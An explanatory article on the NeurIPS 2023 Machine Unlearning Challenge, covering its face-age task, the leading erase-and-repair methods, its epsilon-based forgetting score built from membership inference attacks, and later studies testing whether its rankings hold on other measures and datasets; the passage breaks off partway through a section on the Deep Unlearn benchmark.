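# The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge and what it showed about evaluating unlearning

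## The contest and the methods that won it

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In 2023 a group led by Google researchers ran the first public machine unlearning contest as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. More than a thousand teams wrote programs meant to make a face classifier forget some of the people in its training data. The organizers published their analysis the following June in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). They reported substantial progress by the contest's own score, and the ranking of leading methods stayed largely stable when they varied the scoring procedure. The ranking changed when they used other measures of forgetting, tested on other data, or counted accuracy as well.

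### Why deleting a record is not enough

Removing a photograph's effect on a trained model is harder than deleting the photograph from a database. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) for every example, and the adjustments from thousands or millions of examples end up mixed together but can still leave a trace. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) warned that such attacks sometimes succeed with high accuracy. A stranger could then work out that somebody's data was used to train a model even after the database copy was deleted. On the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge website, the organizers linked the problem to the "right to be forgotten" in European and Canadian privacy law. Mislabelled,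 outdated or harmful training data pose the same technical problem, but the contest focused on privacy.

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence researchers want to remove, and the retain set contains the rest. The obvious way to remove that influence is to discard the original model and train a new one on the retain set only. The forget set has no influence on this retrained model, which therefore serves as the reference for perfect forgetting.

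The reference is a model retrained without the forget set, which can often still classify the ages of people it never saw because it has learned from other faces. In the organizers' analysis, retrained models put 85.6% of the forget-set photographs in the right age group, so a method that makes a model fail on every forgotten face misses the target. Retraining also gives somewhat different results each time, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A good method therefore has to match the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce.

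Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, especially if deletion requests keep arriving. Exact unlearning guarantees the same result as retraining, but for deep networks the only known way to do it is to retrain at least part of the system. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such scheme, SISA, which divides the training data among several sub-models so that only those that saw a deleted example need retraining. SISA saves no computation if the forget set includes data from every sub-model, and it has to be set up before training begins. Some faster methods also come with proofs, but *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides on the contest by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, notes that these mostly cover simple models such as linear and logistic regression, whose training problem is convex (training can't get stuck at a solution that is worse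 than the best one). Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model, would take care of many deletions in advance but make the model less accurate.

Approximate unlearning quickly alters the original model to bring it close to one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but there is no proof that the result is close. The contest dealt only with methods of this kind, for which forgetting has to be measured.

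### Why the organizers wanted a contest

Papers measured unlearning inconsistently. Some reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model, and others the error rate of membership inference attacks. Pedregosa and Triantafillou wrote that this left them unable to compare published methods directly. In their later review, Triantafillou and colleagues added further measures, including the number of training passes a model needs to relearn the forget set and the distance between two sets of weights. The distance between weights is hard to interpret because reordering a network's units can change its weights without changing what it does. Papers that used membership inference attacks also differed greatly in the strength of those attacks, and the stronger ones had shown that earlier work overestimated the privacy its methods gave.

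The contest aimed to compare many unlearning methods using one measure and to draw new methods from people outside the field. In the contest rules, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the organizers described designing a measure of unlearning as a research project in its own right and declined to promise that theirs was free of flaws.

### The task and the rules

In the contest's scenario, a classifier guesses a person's age group from a photograph, and some people later ask for their data to be deleted. The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a collection for research on detecting fake faces, and had labels for ten age groups. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network made mostly of convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights slide over the image. After 30 epochs (full passes through the training data), the original model reached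 98.98% accuracy on the training set and 96.43% on the test set.

The forget set was about 2% of the training data. The organizers put all of a person's photographs in either the forget set or the retain set. One age group was far more common than the others in the data, and nearly all of the forget set came from it, with the rest from one other group. The contest therefore tested one fairly specific kind of deletion request.

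Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, hosted the contest from 11 September to 30 November 2023. It drew 1,338 people from 72 countries, who formed 1,121 teams and made 1,923 submissions. It was the first competition for 500 of the participants, 44 of whom finished in the top 100.

Entrants never saw the face data or the models trained on it, whereas in most Kaggle contests they download the data and send back predictions. The starting kit, announced in the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge's *Starting kit now available* (2023), let them practise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with a simple membership inference attack as a rough score. For the contest itself, teams submitted code. According to Triantafillou's launch message, *Competition launched!* (2023), they only had to replace the contents of one function in a ready-made notebook. Kaggle's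 machines then ran that function 512 times, always with the same retain and forget sets, to see the spread of models it produced. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, or about 56 seconds each. The organizers put this limit at roughly 20% of the time retraining takes in their analysis, but at 10% in their slides.

The organizers published the scoring formula, which combined closeness to the retrained models with accuracy. To stop teams from tailoring methods to the details of the test, they withheld the attacks that fed into the formula and the way they processed the models' outputs. This secrecy offered limited protection, because a public leaderboard showed every team its score and a team could adjust its settings until the score rose. For the final ranking, the organizers therefore ran the methods on a private split, a fresh random division of the data into retain and forget sets.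 That protects against methods that happen to suit one group of people, but much less against methods that suit the score, since the dataset, the type of network and the scoring procedure stayed the same.

According to the slides, the organizers feared before the launch that nobody would beat the simple method they supplied, or that somebody would find a way to win without really unlearning. About 40% of entries on the leaderboard scored above that method, the Finetune baseline, which trains the original model for one more epoch on only the retain set in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades. Whether anybody won without really unlearning is harder to settle, and how the winning methods work is relevant to that question.

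### Erase, then repair

The Finetune baseline relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on different data. But the retain set holds faces much like those in the forget set, so further training on it does little to change the model. Nearly all the leading teams therefore damaged the model first, removing or scrambling part of what it had learned in an "erase" phase, and then trained it on the retain set in a "repair" phase to restore its accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two phases are not strictly separate, because repair also erases.

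*Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of the team that came second, points out that retraining amounts to setting every weight to a random value and then training on the retain set. Resetting only some of the weights and training for a shorter time should therefore resemble retraining, while taking less computation.

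**Fanchuan**, the winner, is the least like this. It resets nothing and works directly on the forget set.

1. It goes through the forget set once and pushes the model towards giving each of the ten age groups the same probability. In symbols, it minimizes Σ *p*ₖ log(10*p*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to group *k*; the sum is zero when every *p*ₖ is one tenth.
2. It makes another pass through the forget set, comparing each batch with a random batch from the retain set and changing the weights so that the model's outputs on the two become less alike.
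3. It trains for one epoch on the retain set in the ordinary way, then returns to step 2, for eight rounds in all. Larger batches let the team fit in eight rounds instead of six.

Intentionally or not, the first step goes too far, because a retrained model does not assign equal probability to every age group when shown an unfamiliar face. The alternating rounds then have to bring the outputs back to something plausible.

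The second-place method, **Kookmin**, resets weights selected by their gradients. A weight's gradient on some data measures how much, and in which direction, the model's error on that data would change if the weight were increased slightly.

1. The method computes each weight's gradient on the forget set and on an equally large sample of the retain set, and subtracts one from the other.
2. It resets the 30% of convolutional weights for which the difference is smallest.
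3. It trains on the retain set for five epochs, with the surviving convolutional weights learning at a tenth of the speed of the reset ones.

If a weight has gradients of 0.8 on the retain set and 0.7 on the forget set, both sets push it in the same direction. Training on the retain set would then tend to preserve what the weight learned from the forget set, so the method resets it. If the gradients are 0.8 and −0.5, the sets push in opposite directions, and the method leaves the weight to ordinary training. The rule is crude in one respect, because the difference is also small when both gradients are small. In their 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of how the gradients on the two sets are distributed.

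**Sebastian**, in fourth place, comes closest to starting again.

1. It ranks the weights in the convolutional and final layers by absolute size and resets the smallest 99% to fresh random values.
2. It trains on the retain set for only 3.2 epochs, giving rare age groups extra weight.
3. During that training it adds a penalty, (*H* − *H*₀)², where *H* is the entropy of the new model's prediction (how evenly it spreads its probability over the age groups) and *H*₀ that of the original model's prediction for the same photograph.

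Small weights contribute least to a network's outputs, which may be why the network keeps so much of its accuracy after losing nearly all of them. The penalty is there because a model rebuilt so quickly can predict the right age group with the wrong degree of confidence, and the contest's attacks used confidence.

The other leading methods are variations on the pattern. The organizers could not reproduce the fifth-placed entry and left it out of their analysis.

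| Rank | Method | Erase | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Seif | Adds random noise to the convolutional weights | Trains on the retain set, counting the commonest age group most |
| 5 | Convolution Transpose | Flips each grid of convolutional weights across its diagonal | Trains on the retain set; about half the 512 runs instead fine-tune on made-up labels that imitate a retrained model's errors |
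| 6 | Amnesiacs | Resets the first and last layers | Copies the original model's outputs on held-out images, then trains on the retain set |
| 7 | Sun | Resets the last layer and repeatedly adds noise to random layers | Trains on the retain set |
| 8 | Forget | Resets random layers, in three or four cycles | Copies the original model's outputs on slightly noisy retain-set images |

Five of these eight methods (Seif, Sebastian, Amnesiacs, Sun and Forget) don't use the photographs in the forget set at all. They damage the model indiscriminately, then rely on training with the retain set to restore only what should remain. This is legitimate, since retraining ignores the forget set too, but it means a method could place high in the contest without locating anybody's data in the model.

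Some of the gains also came from variation between runs. Ahn, Lee and colleagues report in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* that the Forget team scored 0.0486 by resetting the layers that a standard importance measure selected, slightly below plain fine-tuning at 0.0496. Resetting layers at random scored 0.0617. They think the importance measure did worse because it selects the same layers every time, which makes the 512 unlearned models too similar, whereas retrained models differ from one another. This plausibly explains their own result, but it can hardly be a general rule, because the winning method, Fanchuan, adds no noise of its own and is the most deterministic of the methods the organizers analysed.

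## How the contest measured forgetting

The contest scored the whole distribution of models a method produces by measuring how easily someone could tell a batch of unlearned models from a batch of retrained ones. Resetting layers at random could therefore help the Forget team.

### The definition

Take any set *R* of possible models. Let *P*(*R*) be the probability that retraining produces a model in *R*, and *Q*(*R*) the probability that training on all the data and then unlearning does. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues use, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, whichever set *R* is chosen,

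*P*(*R*) ≤ e^ε · *Q*(*R*) + δ

and

*Q*(*R*) ≤ e^ε · *P*(*R*) + δ.

For any property a model might have, such as giving a certain photograph's correct age group a probability above 90%, unlearning has to produce models with that property about as often as retraining does. The two methods' probabilities of producing such a model can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two methods produce identical distributions of models and the unlearning is exact. An ε of 0.5 permits a factor of about 1.65, and an ε of 6 permits a factor of about 400.

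The contest's definition takes its form from differential privacy, but it is weaker than the definitions of unlearning it draws on. Those must hold for every dataset and forget set, while the contest's applies to one fixed dataset and forget set. A method could therefore satisfy it for the people in that forget set and fail for others. The definition is also weaker than group-level differential privacy, which limits the combined effect of any *k* training examples. According to the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge's scoring document, a model trained with that protection satisfies the definition for any forget set of up to *k* examples without any unlearning.

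### From a photograph to an epsilon

Nobody can check these inequalities for every set of models, so the organizers estimated ε from attacks. Here an attack is a rule that labels each model "unlearned" or "retrained". Suppose it wrongly labels a fraction *a* of the unlearned models "retrained", and a fraction *b* of the retrained models "unlearned". Now let *R* be all the models it labels "retrained". Retraining lands in *R* with probability 1 − *b* and unlearning with probability *a*, so the first inequality becomes 1 − *b* ≤ e^ε·*a* + δ. Rearranging gives a minimum value for ε. The second inequality, applied to the models labelled "unlearned", gives another, and the estimate is the larger of the two:

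ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − *a*)/*b*), ln((1 − δ − *b*)/*a*) }.

With δ = 0, an attack that does no better than a coin toss has *a* = *b* = 0.5, and the estimated epsilon is zero. Low error rates give a high epsilon, which means poor forgetting.

The contest applied this to each photograph in the forget set separately:

1. Run the unlearning method 512 times and collect 512 retrained models, all with different random seeds.
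2. Show the photograph to every model and record the probability *p* that it gives to the correct age group. Rescale this as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values crowded near 1 (0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9) and brings their distribution closer to a bell curve.
3. Try many attacks on these numbers. A single-threshold attack assigns everything above a cut-off to the group with the higher median. A double-threshold attack assigns everything between two cut-offs to the group whose values are more tightly bunched.
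4. Calculate epsilon for each attack and keep the largest, since good unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.

The organizers found the double-threshold attacks important. Some methods produce confidences that are centred correctly but spread too narrowly or too widely, and no single threshold separates these well from the retrained models' confidences. Rules with three or more thresholds would catch more patterns, but would also be more likely to fit chance patterns in the particular 512 models.

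For example, with δ = 0, suppose the strongest attack mislabels 10% of the unlearned models and 20% of the retrained ones. The two candidates for epsilon are ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50 and ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so this photograph's epsilon is the larger value, 2.08.

The contest attacks each photograph separately because some are harder for a model than others. A confidence of 0.7 may be normal for a retrained model on one face and very unusual on another, so pooling all the faces would make the comparison less precise.

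The organizers treated error rates of zero separately. When an attack made no mistakes, they set epsilon to infinity. When only one of the two error rates was zero, the formula would also give infinity, even if the attack mislabeled 90% of the other group. The organizers attributed such cases to having too few models and discarded the attack. This may discard some strong attacks as well as chance results, though a slightly different threshold that produces one mistake of each kind will often give a high epsilon too.

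### From epsilons to a final score

The organizers then converted each photograph's epsilon into points. They divided the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5, with each bin worth half as many points as the one before it. The range stops at 6.5 because the smallest nonzero error rate measurable with 512 models is 1/512, which makes the largest finite epsilon ln 511 ≈ 6.24. The last column of the table gives the error rate that corresponds to each bin, assuming the attack makes both kinds of mistake equally often and δ = 0.

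| Epsilon | Points | Attack's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 50% to 38% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 38% to 27% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 27% to 18% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.125 | 18% to 12% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.0625 | 12% to 8% |
| … | … | … |
| 6 to 6.5 | 0.0002 | 0.25% to 0.15% |

A photograph in bin *n* earns 2/2ⁿ points, counting bins from 1. (The formula in Triantafillou and colleagues' paper, read literally, counts from 0, which would double every score but leave the methods in the same order.) The photograph in the illustration above, with an epsilon of 2.08, earns 0.0625 points. Forgetting quality, *F*, is the average number of points over the forget set.

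Entrants scored well below the maximum of 1. Leaving accuracy aside, a method would get about the Forget team's score of 0.0617 if every photograph had an epsilon between 2 and 2.5, or if 6% of the photographs were in the best bin and the rest had an epsilon close to 6.

Those two outcomes would be very different for the people in the photographs, but an average can't distinguish them. Suppose one method leaves half the photographs at ε = 0.3 and the other half at ε = 6. It scores (1 + 0.0002)/2, or about 0.5. A second method that leaves every photograph at ε = 0.7 also scores 0.5. An attack with equal error rates misclassifies only one model in 400 for half the photographs under the first method, but about one in three for every photograph under the second.

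The halving also gives most of the available points to photographs that a method has nearly forgotten. Reducing one photograph's epsilon from 0.6 to 0.4 earns half a point, while reducing another's from 6 to 3 earns about 0.015. A contestant trying to climb the leaderboard would therefore gain more by working on the nearly forgotten photographs than by improving the worst cases.

The organizers had considered scoring each method by its largest epsilon instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would fail to separate the methods, many of which were about equally bad in the worst case. They also considered quantiles, but thought bins gave a more detailed comparison. These reasons are sensible for a contest, but the resulting score, *F*, doesn't follow the definition closely. Each photograph's confidence is calculated from the model, so the model's true epsilon can't be lower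 than the true epsilon of its worst photograph. By the definition, the first method in the illustration has an epsilon of at least 6, whatever its average.

The final score adjusts *F* for accuracy:

final score = *F* × (unlearned accuracy ÷ retrained accuracy on the retain set) × (unlearned accuracy ÷ retrained accuracy on the test set).

This penalty is fairly mild. If both accuracies fall to 90% of the retrained models' level, the method keeps 81% of its *F*, whereas moving every photograph to the next better bin doubles *F*. A method could therefore lose nearly 30% of its accuracy on both sets without lowering its score, if every photograph also moved to the next better bin. The formula doesn't include speed, so finishing well within the eight-hour limit didn't raise the score.

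### Why an attack's accuracy is not enough

Another approach, common in papers on unlearning, takes much less computation. It runs one membership inference attack on the unlearned model and reports how often the attack succeeds. A lower success rate is taken to mean better forgetting. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, object that retraining, which forgets perfectly, need not get the best result on this measure, because attacks make mistakes that depend on the type of attack and the data it uses. For example, if the forget set contains easy photographs, a retrained model will be confident about them too, and an attack that relies on high confidence will misclassify them as training data. An unlearning method can then score better than retraining by making the model less confident about them than a retrained model would be.

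Tu and colleagues found such a case with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 under weak differential privacy (ε = 50). On a scale where a higher score means the attack did worse, retraining scored 0.479 and SalUn, an approximate method that changes only selected weights, scored slightly higher at 0.488. More surprisingly, for models trained without differential privacy, all six approximate methods scored lower (0.244 to 0.325) than leaving the model unchanged (0.380).

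Their alternative is a game modelled on the ones cryptographers use to define security. They divide the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. One player trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then makes it unlearn the forget set. The other player, the adversary, receives examples from either the forget set or the test set and has to guess which. The adversary's "advantage" is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" for examples from the forget set and how often it does so for examples from the test set, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best adversary.

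Retraining scores exactly 1 on this measure. Every division of the data has a twin in which the forget and test sets are swapped, and the swap doesn't affect retraining, which uses only the retain set. If an attack is biased towards certain photographs, the bias helps it in one division and hurts it equally in the other. Averaging over all divisions would take too long, so Tu and colleagues' practical version, the SWAP test, uses one division and its twin. Two unrelated random divisions would not work, because an adversary could memorize which examples are in both forget sets and which are in both test sets, and so win against any method, including retraining.

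Tu and colleagues use six data points to show that a simpler correction, subtracting the attack's accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned one, can fail. Their attack assigns a point to the forget set if the estimated probability that it belongs there is at least 0.5. On a retrained model, the estimates are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 for the first three points and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 for the others. Two faulty unlearning methods raise the estimate for every forgotten point, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. If the last three points are the forget set, neither method moves an estimate across 0.5, so the attack is as accurate as on the retrained model and the subtraction gives zero for both. The SWAP test gives advantages of 1/6 and 1/3, correctly ranking the second method as worse.

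Unlearning Quality also comes with a limited mathematical guarantee. If a method provably satisfies a stricter form of the (ε, δ) definition, one that covers every forget set, the advantage is at most 2(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)). With δ = 0, this bound reaches 1 at ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and is uninformative for larger ε. The experiments started at ε = 50, so they don't test the bound, though they do show quality falling as ε rises, as expected. The measure also depends on the attacks available. A model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks.

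The contest's score deals with biased attacks differently, by comparing unlearned and retrained models on the same photograph. Tu and colleagues called it rather rigorous but extremely time-consuming, and left it out of their experiments. They also noted that retraining isn't guaranteed a perfect score on it. The reason is probably chance. Suppose the organizers compared two batches of 512 retrained models, and four models from one batch but only one from the other fell above some high threshold. With δ = 0, the estimate would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which earns 0.25 points even though the two batches come from the same distribution. Keeping the strongest of many attacks makes such accidents more likely to affect the score. The organizers knew that confidence bounds on the error rates would be safer, but mainly used plain estimates to save computation.

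### How many models the score needs

Training models takes most of the procedure's compute. Triantafillou and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining the models. In the table, *N* is the number of models of each kind used in each estimate of *F*, and *E* is the number of times they repeat the estimate to see how much it varies. The totals are for *N* = 1,024 and *E* = 20, the values used in most of their later experiments.

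| Setup | Original models trained | Retrained models trained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | *E* × *N* | *E* × *N* | 40,960 |
| Bootstrapping | 8*N* | 8*N* | 16,384 |
| Reuse-N-N | *N* | *N* | 2,048 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | *N* | 1,025 |

The "Full" setup trains all models afresh for each estimate and is statistically correct. Bootstrapping trains one pool of models and draws *N* of them at random for each estimate, allowing repeats. "Reuse-N-N" trains *N* original and *N* retrained models once and repeats only the unlearning. "Reuse-N-1" also reuses the *N* retrained models, but starts every unlearning run from the same original model. The contest used "Reuse-N-1" with *N* = 512 and a single estimate, so it needed only 513 trained models for each split of the data.

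The saving has a statistical price. In the definition, the original model is itself random, because training is, and Reuse-N-1 sees only one draw. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why more unlearning runs can't make up for this. If researchers train *I* original models and unlearn each one *J* times, the variance of their average result is

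(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/*J*)/*I*,

where σ²_train is the variance due to the choice of original model and σ²_unlearn the variance due to randomness in unlearning. With *I* = 1, the first term stays the same however large *J* becomes.

One of the methods Lanyon and colleagues tested was UNSIR. When it had to forget a whole class of images, the variance in forget-set accuracy averaged 38.6 due to the original model and 22.9 due to the unlearning run. With those variances, the mean accuracy over 512 runs from one original model would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 for one run from each of 512 original models. This suggests that an entry's result in the contest could depend on which original model it happened to start from. The figures don't show how large the error was in the contest, because the variance due to the original model ranged from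 almost zero for some methods to about 455 for another, and accuracy is a different measure from epsilon.

Even the setup that needs the least computation requires training hundreds of models to check an unlearning method, which is meant to avoid retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that needing this for every deletion would defeat the purpose. A company could instead test a method once and then reuse it, but only with good evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets and new data. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) points out that Tu and colleagues' game also needs models trained on several divisions of the data, and proposes a test that needs no retrained model.

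### What the score leaves out

The contest's attacks use only the probability each model assigns to the correct age group. They ignore the other nine probabilities and the weights. The organizers chose to compare outputs because a network has too many weights to compare directly, and they cite earlier work in which access to the weights did not always improve an attack. But traces of the forgotten data that don't affect this probability don't lower a method's score.

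The organizers also fixed δ at a single small value, although a full comparison would plot ε against δ. The choice can matter for rare failures. If a method leaves an unmistakable trace in one run out of a thousand, its ε is infinite at δ = 0 but could be close to zero at δ = 0.001. The organizers also conceded that combining forgetting, accuracy and speed in one number loses information about each. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) attributes the known faults in evaluating unlearning to the use of scores at all, and argues that researchers should define unlearning by whether anybody can distinguish the result from a retrained model. The contest started from a definition of that kind, but its use of averaging lost part of that definition.

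Testing photographs one at a time may also miss small traces that add up. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test many examples together. In each run, they train a model on the retain set and a random half of a pool of data batches, then unlearn that half. An auditor uses the unlearned model to guess whether each batch was used in training, and may abstain when unsure. If unlearning worked, about half the guesses should be right. The researchers use the number of correct guesses over several runs to calculate a lower bound on the true epsilon at a chosen confidence level.

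These minimum values often exceeded 50 for methods without a proof, including fine-tuning on the retain set, but were very small for methods with a proof. The contest's scale stops at about 6.24. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Sarmasarkar and colleagues' auditor also has access to the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. But unlike *F*, their figure is a lower bound on the epsilon in the formal guarantee, with a known risk of error.

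Another objection is to using a retrained model as the reference. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, shows that two models trained from scratch on the same permitted data can have different output distributions if their batch sizes differ. A test for any difference would then report failed unlearning even though neither model had anything to unlearn. The contest's score has the same weakness in principle, since a method could lose points for training on the retain set in an unusual way even if no influence of the forget set remained. Ribero proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original one. This avoids these false alarms but is a weaker test, because a model can be closer to the retrained model than to the original and still contain traces of the forget set.

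## Where the rankings held and where they changed

The leading methods stayed in largely the same order when Triantafillou and colleagues recalculated forgetting quality, *F*, with more models or a more careful attack, but not when they changed the measure or the data. In later tests by other researchers, the winner, Fanchuan, fell behind most of the other leading entries.

### The same score, calculated differently

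Three of the four setups for obtaining the models (Full, bootstrapping and Reuse-N-N) gave similar values of *F* and the same ranking of methods. This is useful because Reuse-N-N takes far less computation than Full.

The exception was Reuse-N-1, the contest's setup, which underestimated Fanchuan's *F*, so Fanchuan won under a setup that probably counted against it. The organizers suggest that the underestimate arose because Fanchuan adds no noise of its own. Its runs from a single original model may be too alike to cover the range of retrained models, especially if that model is an unlucky draw.

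The organizers also checked whether the attack was overfitting. In the contest, they chose the best thresholds for each photograph and calculated the error rates on the same models, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. This time, they chose the thresholds on one batch of models and calculated the error rates on a fresh batch. They smoothed the fresh results because epsilon would have been undefined if an attack happened to make no errors of one kind. *F* rose, as expected with a weaker attack, but the order of the methods stayed the same, even when the organizers varied the size of the fresh batch.

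These checks make it unlikely that the order is an accident of sampling. They don't show that *F* measures the right thing, because every version used the same faces, type of network, single output and points scale. The scale alone could affect which method looks best. For example, the Forget method came eighth in the contest, but unlike the other top methods, it left very few photographs with an epsilon above 4, so someone worried about the worst-protected people might prefer it.

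The stable order also differs from the contest's order. Sebastian and Forget have the two highest values of *F* in the analysis, but they placed fourth and eighth in the contest. The contest ranked entries by final score, which includes accuracy, and used only one original model.

### Progress by the contest's own score

The organizers compared seven leading entries with five published methods:

- **NegGrad+** increases the model's error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set.
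- **SCRUB** does something similar, using the original model's outputs as a guide.
- **Random Label** trains on the forget set with random labels, then on the retain set.
- **SalUn** is a version of Random Label that changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- **L1 Sparse** fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero.

Several of the entries beat the published methods on both *F* and the final score.

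The organizers acknowledge that the comparison favoured the entrants. Entrants had spent up to eleven weeks improving their code against a leaderboard that showed this score, while the published methods came from researchers who may have had other measures in mind. To compensate, the organizers tuned the published methods on the final score too. For most of these methods, they tried three values for each of three settings (27 combinations) and averaged ten estimates for each combination. They called this tuning "optimistic" because a company could rarely do this much of it.

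This answers only part of the objection, because tuning adjusts a method's settings, while the entrants could also design their methods to suit the score. The search was also fairly narrow. The best value for NegGrad+'s balance between the retain and forget sets was the most extreme one tried, so a wider search might have found a better one. And the organizers were comparing five published methods with the best of more than a thousand teams' work, though the private split should have removed some of the luck in that selection.

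The organizers concluded that the leading entries showed "substantial progress" according to their metric. In a talk that year, the lead organizer also limited the claim to that metric. In *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) asked whether algorithms developed for one metric should be expected to work well on another. The organizers' results suggest that they often don't work well on other metrics.

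### Other measures of forgetting

The accuracy gap is arguably the most common measure in the literature. It is the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, so smaller is better. The Finetune baseline classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, against 85.6% for retrained models, a gap of 8 percentage points. Finetune also had the lowest *F*, so the two measures agree that it did badly. (Triantafillou and colleagues call its gap the "lowest", evidently a slip, since they also count it as a poor result.)

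Several of the other methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different values of *F*, and the organizers concluded that the gap is a poor substitute for their score. For example, if retrained models give a photograph's correct age group a probability of about 0.7 and unlearned models give it about 0.95, both classify the photograph correctly. The photograph then adds nothing to the accuracy gap, but an attacker could tell the retrained models from the unlearned ones almost every time. Errors on different photographs can also cancel out when accuracy is averaged.

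The organizers then tried a simple membership inference attack, training a classifier to distinguish a model's losses (its errors, weighted by confidence) on the forget set from its losses on the test set. Unlearning usually aims to bring such an attack down to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But the contest's forget set came almost entirely from one age group, so its losses could differ from the test set's even for a model that had never been trained on it. The organizers therefore compared the attack's accuracy on 500 unlearned models with its accuracy on 500 retrained ones.

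On this measure the contest entries again seemed to do better than Finetune, but their order was different, and Sebastian no longer had the clear lead it had on *F*. Because the error bars were wide, the simple attack's results are only weak evidence that the order really changes, but they can't confirm the contest's ranking either.

All of these measures use only a model's outputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that many unlearning methods for image classifiers score well on outputs while barely changing the network's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This is a reason for caution about output scores in general, but it doesn't test the contest's ranking, because the paper studies forgetting whole classes and its measures aren't sensitive enough to detect the removal of single examples.

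### What the methods cost in accuracy

Sebastian had the highest *F* and also lost the most when the organizers adjusted for accuracy. A large loss is unsurprising because the method resets so much of the network.

The other methods had different weaknesses. Kookmin and Seif kept high accuracy on the retain set but lost more accuracy on the test set, so their models did worse on new faces than their retain-set accuracy would suggest. Forget lost more accuracy on the retain set than on the test set. SCRUB, one of the published methods, kept both accuracies high but had a low *F*.

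The choice between such methods depends on the application. The final score lets a high *F* make up for lost accuracy, but a company whose classifier must stay above a fixed accuracy would have to rule out some methods, however well they forget.

### A second dataset

An unlearning method is much more useful if it works on new data without extensive adjustment. To test whether methods could do this, the organizers used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, sorted by writer. They made it as similar to the face data as they could, cutting it to the same size and putting all of each writer's images in either the forget set or the retain set. The forget set contained 467 of the 24,320 training images, again about 2%.

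The organizers first ran the methods with the settings from the face data, then tuned them lightly, trying three values for each of three settings. Only some contest entries still beat the published methods. Random Label did notably well after tuning and overtook some of the entries. Sebastian was by far the best method with its original settings and remained among the strongest after tuning. None of the settings the organizers tried worked well for Fanchuan.

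Fanchuan may be unusually hard to transfer because it alternates between erasing and repairing, and the two have to stay in balance. This explanation fits another experiment on the face data, in which the organizers replaced the repair phases of Kookmin and Fanchuan with Seif's, which uses a higher learning rate for batches with many photographs from the most common age group. Kookmin improved slightly, while Fanchuan got worse and its results became more variable. The organizers suspect that changing the learning rate from batch to batch destabilizes a method that keeps switching between erasing and repairing.

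The FEMNIST test gives little evidence of how good each method could become. The organizers point out that a method that fails after light tuning might do well after extensive tuning, which could also change the ranking again. Seif was at a particular disadvantage because the organizers had to remove its age-group weighting, which was written for the ten groups in the face data. Still, even the light tuning relied on hundreds of retrained models, which is a lot by practical standards.

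### Eighteen methods on five datasets

*Deep Unlearn*, by Cadet and colleagues (revised in 2025), made a much broader comparison. They tested 18 methods, including the contest's top seven, on five image datasets with two types of network. One was a ResNet-18 like the contest's, and the other was TinyViT, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used UTKFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age, only with the ResNet-18, which made nine combinations of dataset and network. For each combination they started from ten original models.

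One of their two main measures, *retention deviation*, compares the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a retrained model. For each of the retain, forget and test sets, they divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's and take the distance from 1. They then add the three distances, so a perfect match scores 0. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Kookmin's ratios with the ResNet-18 were 0.91, 0.69 and 0.69, so its deviation was 0.09 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.71.

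*Indiscernibility* is 1 − |2*m* − 1|, where *m* is the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack. It equals 1 when the attack does no better than guessing and 0.8 when the attack is right 60% of the time.

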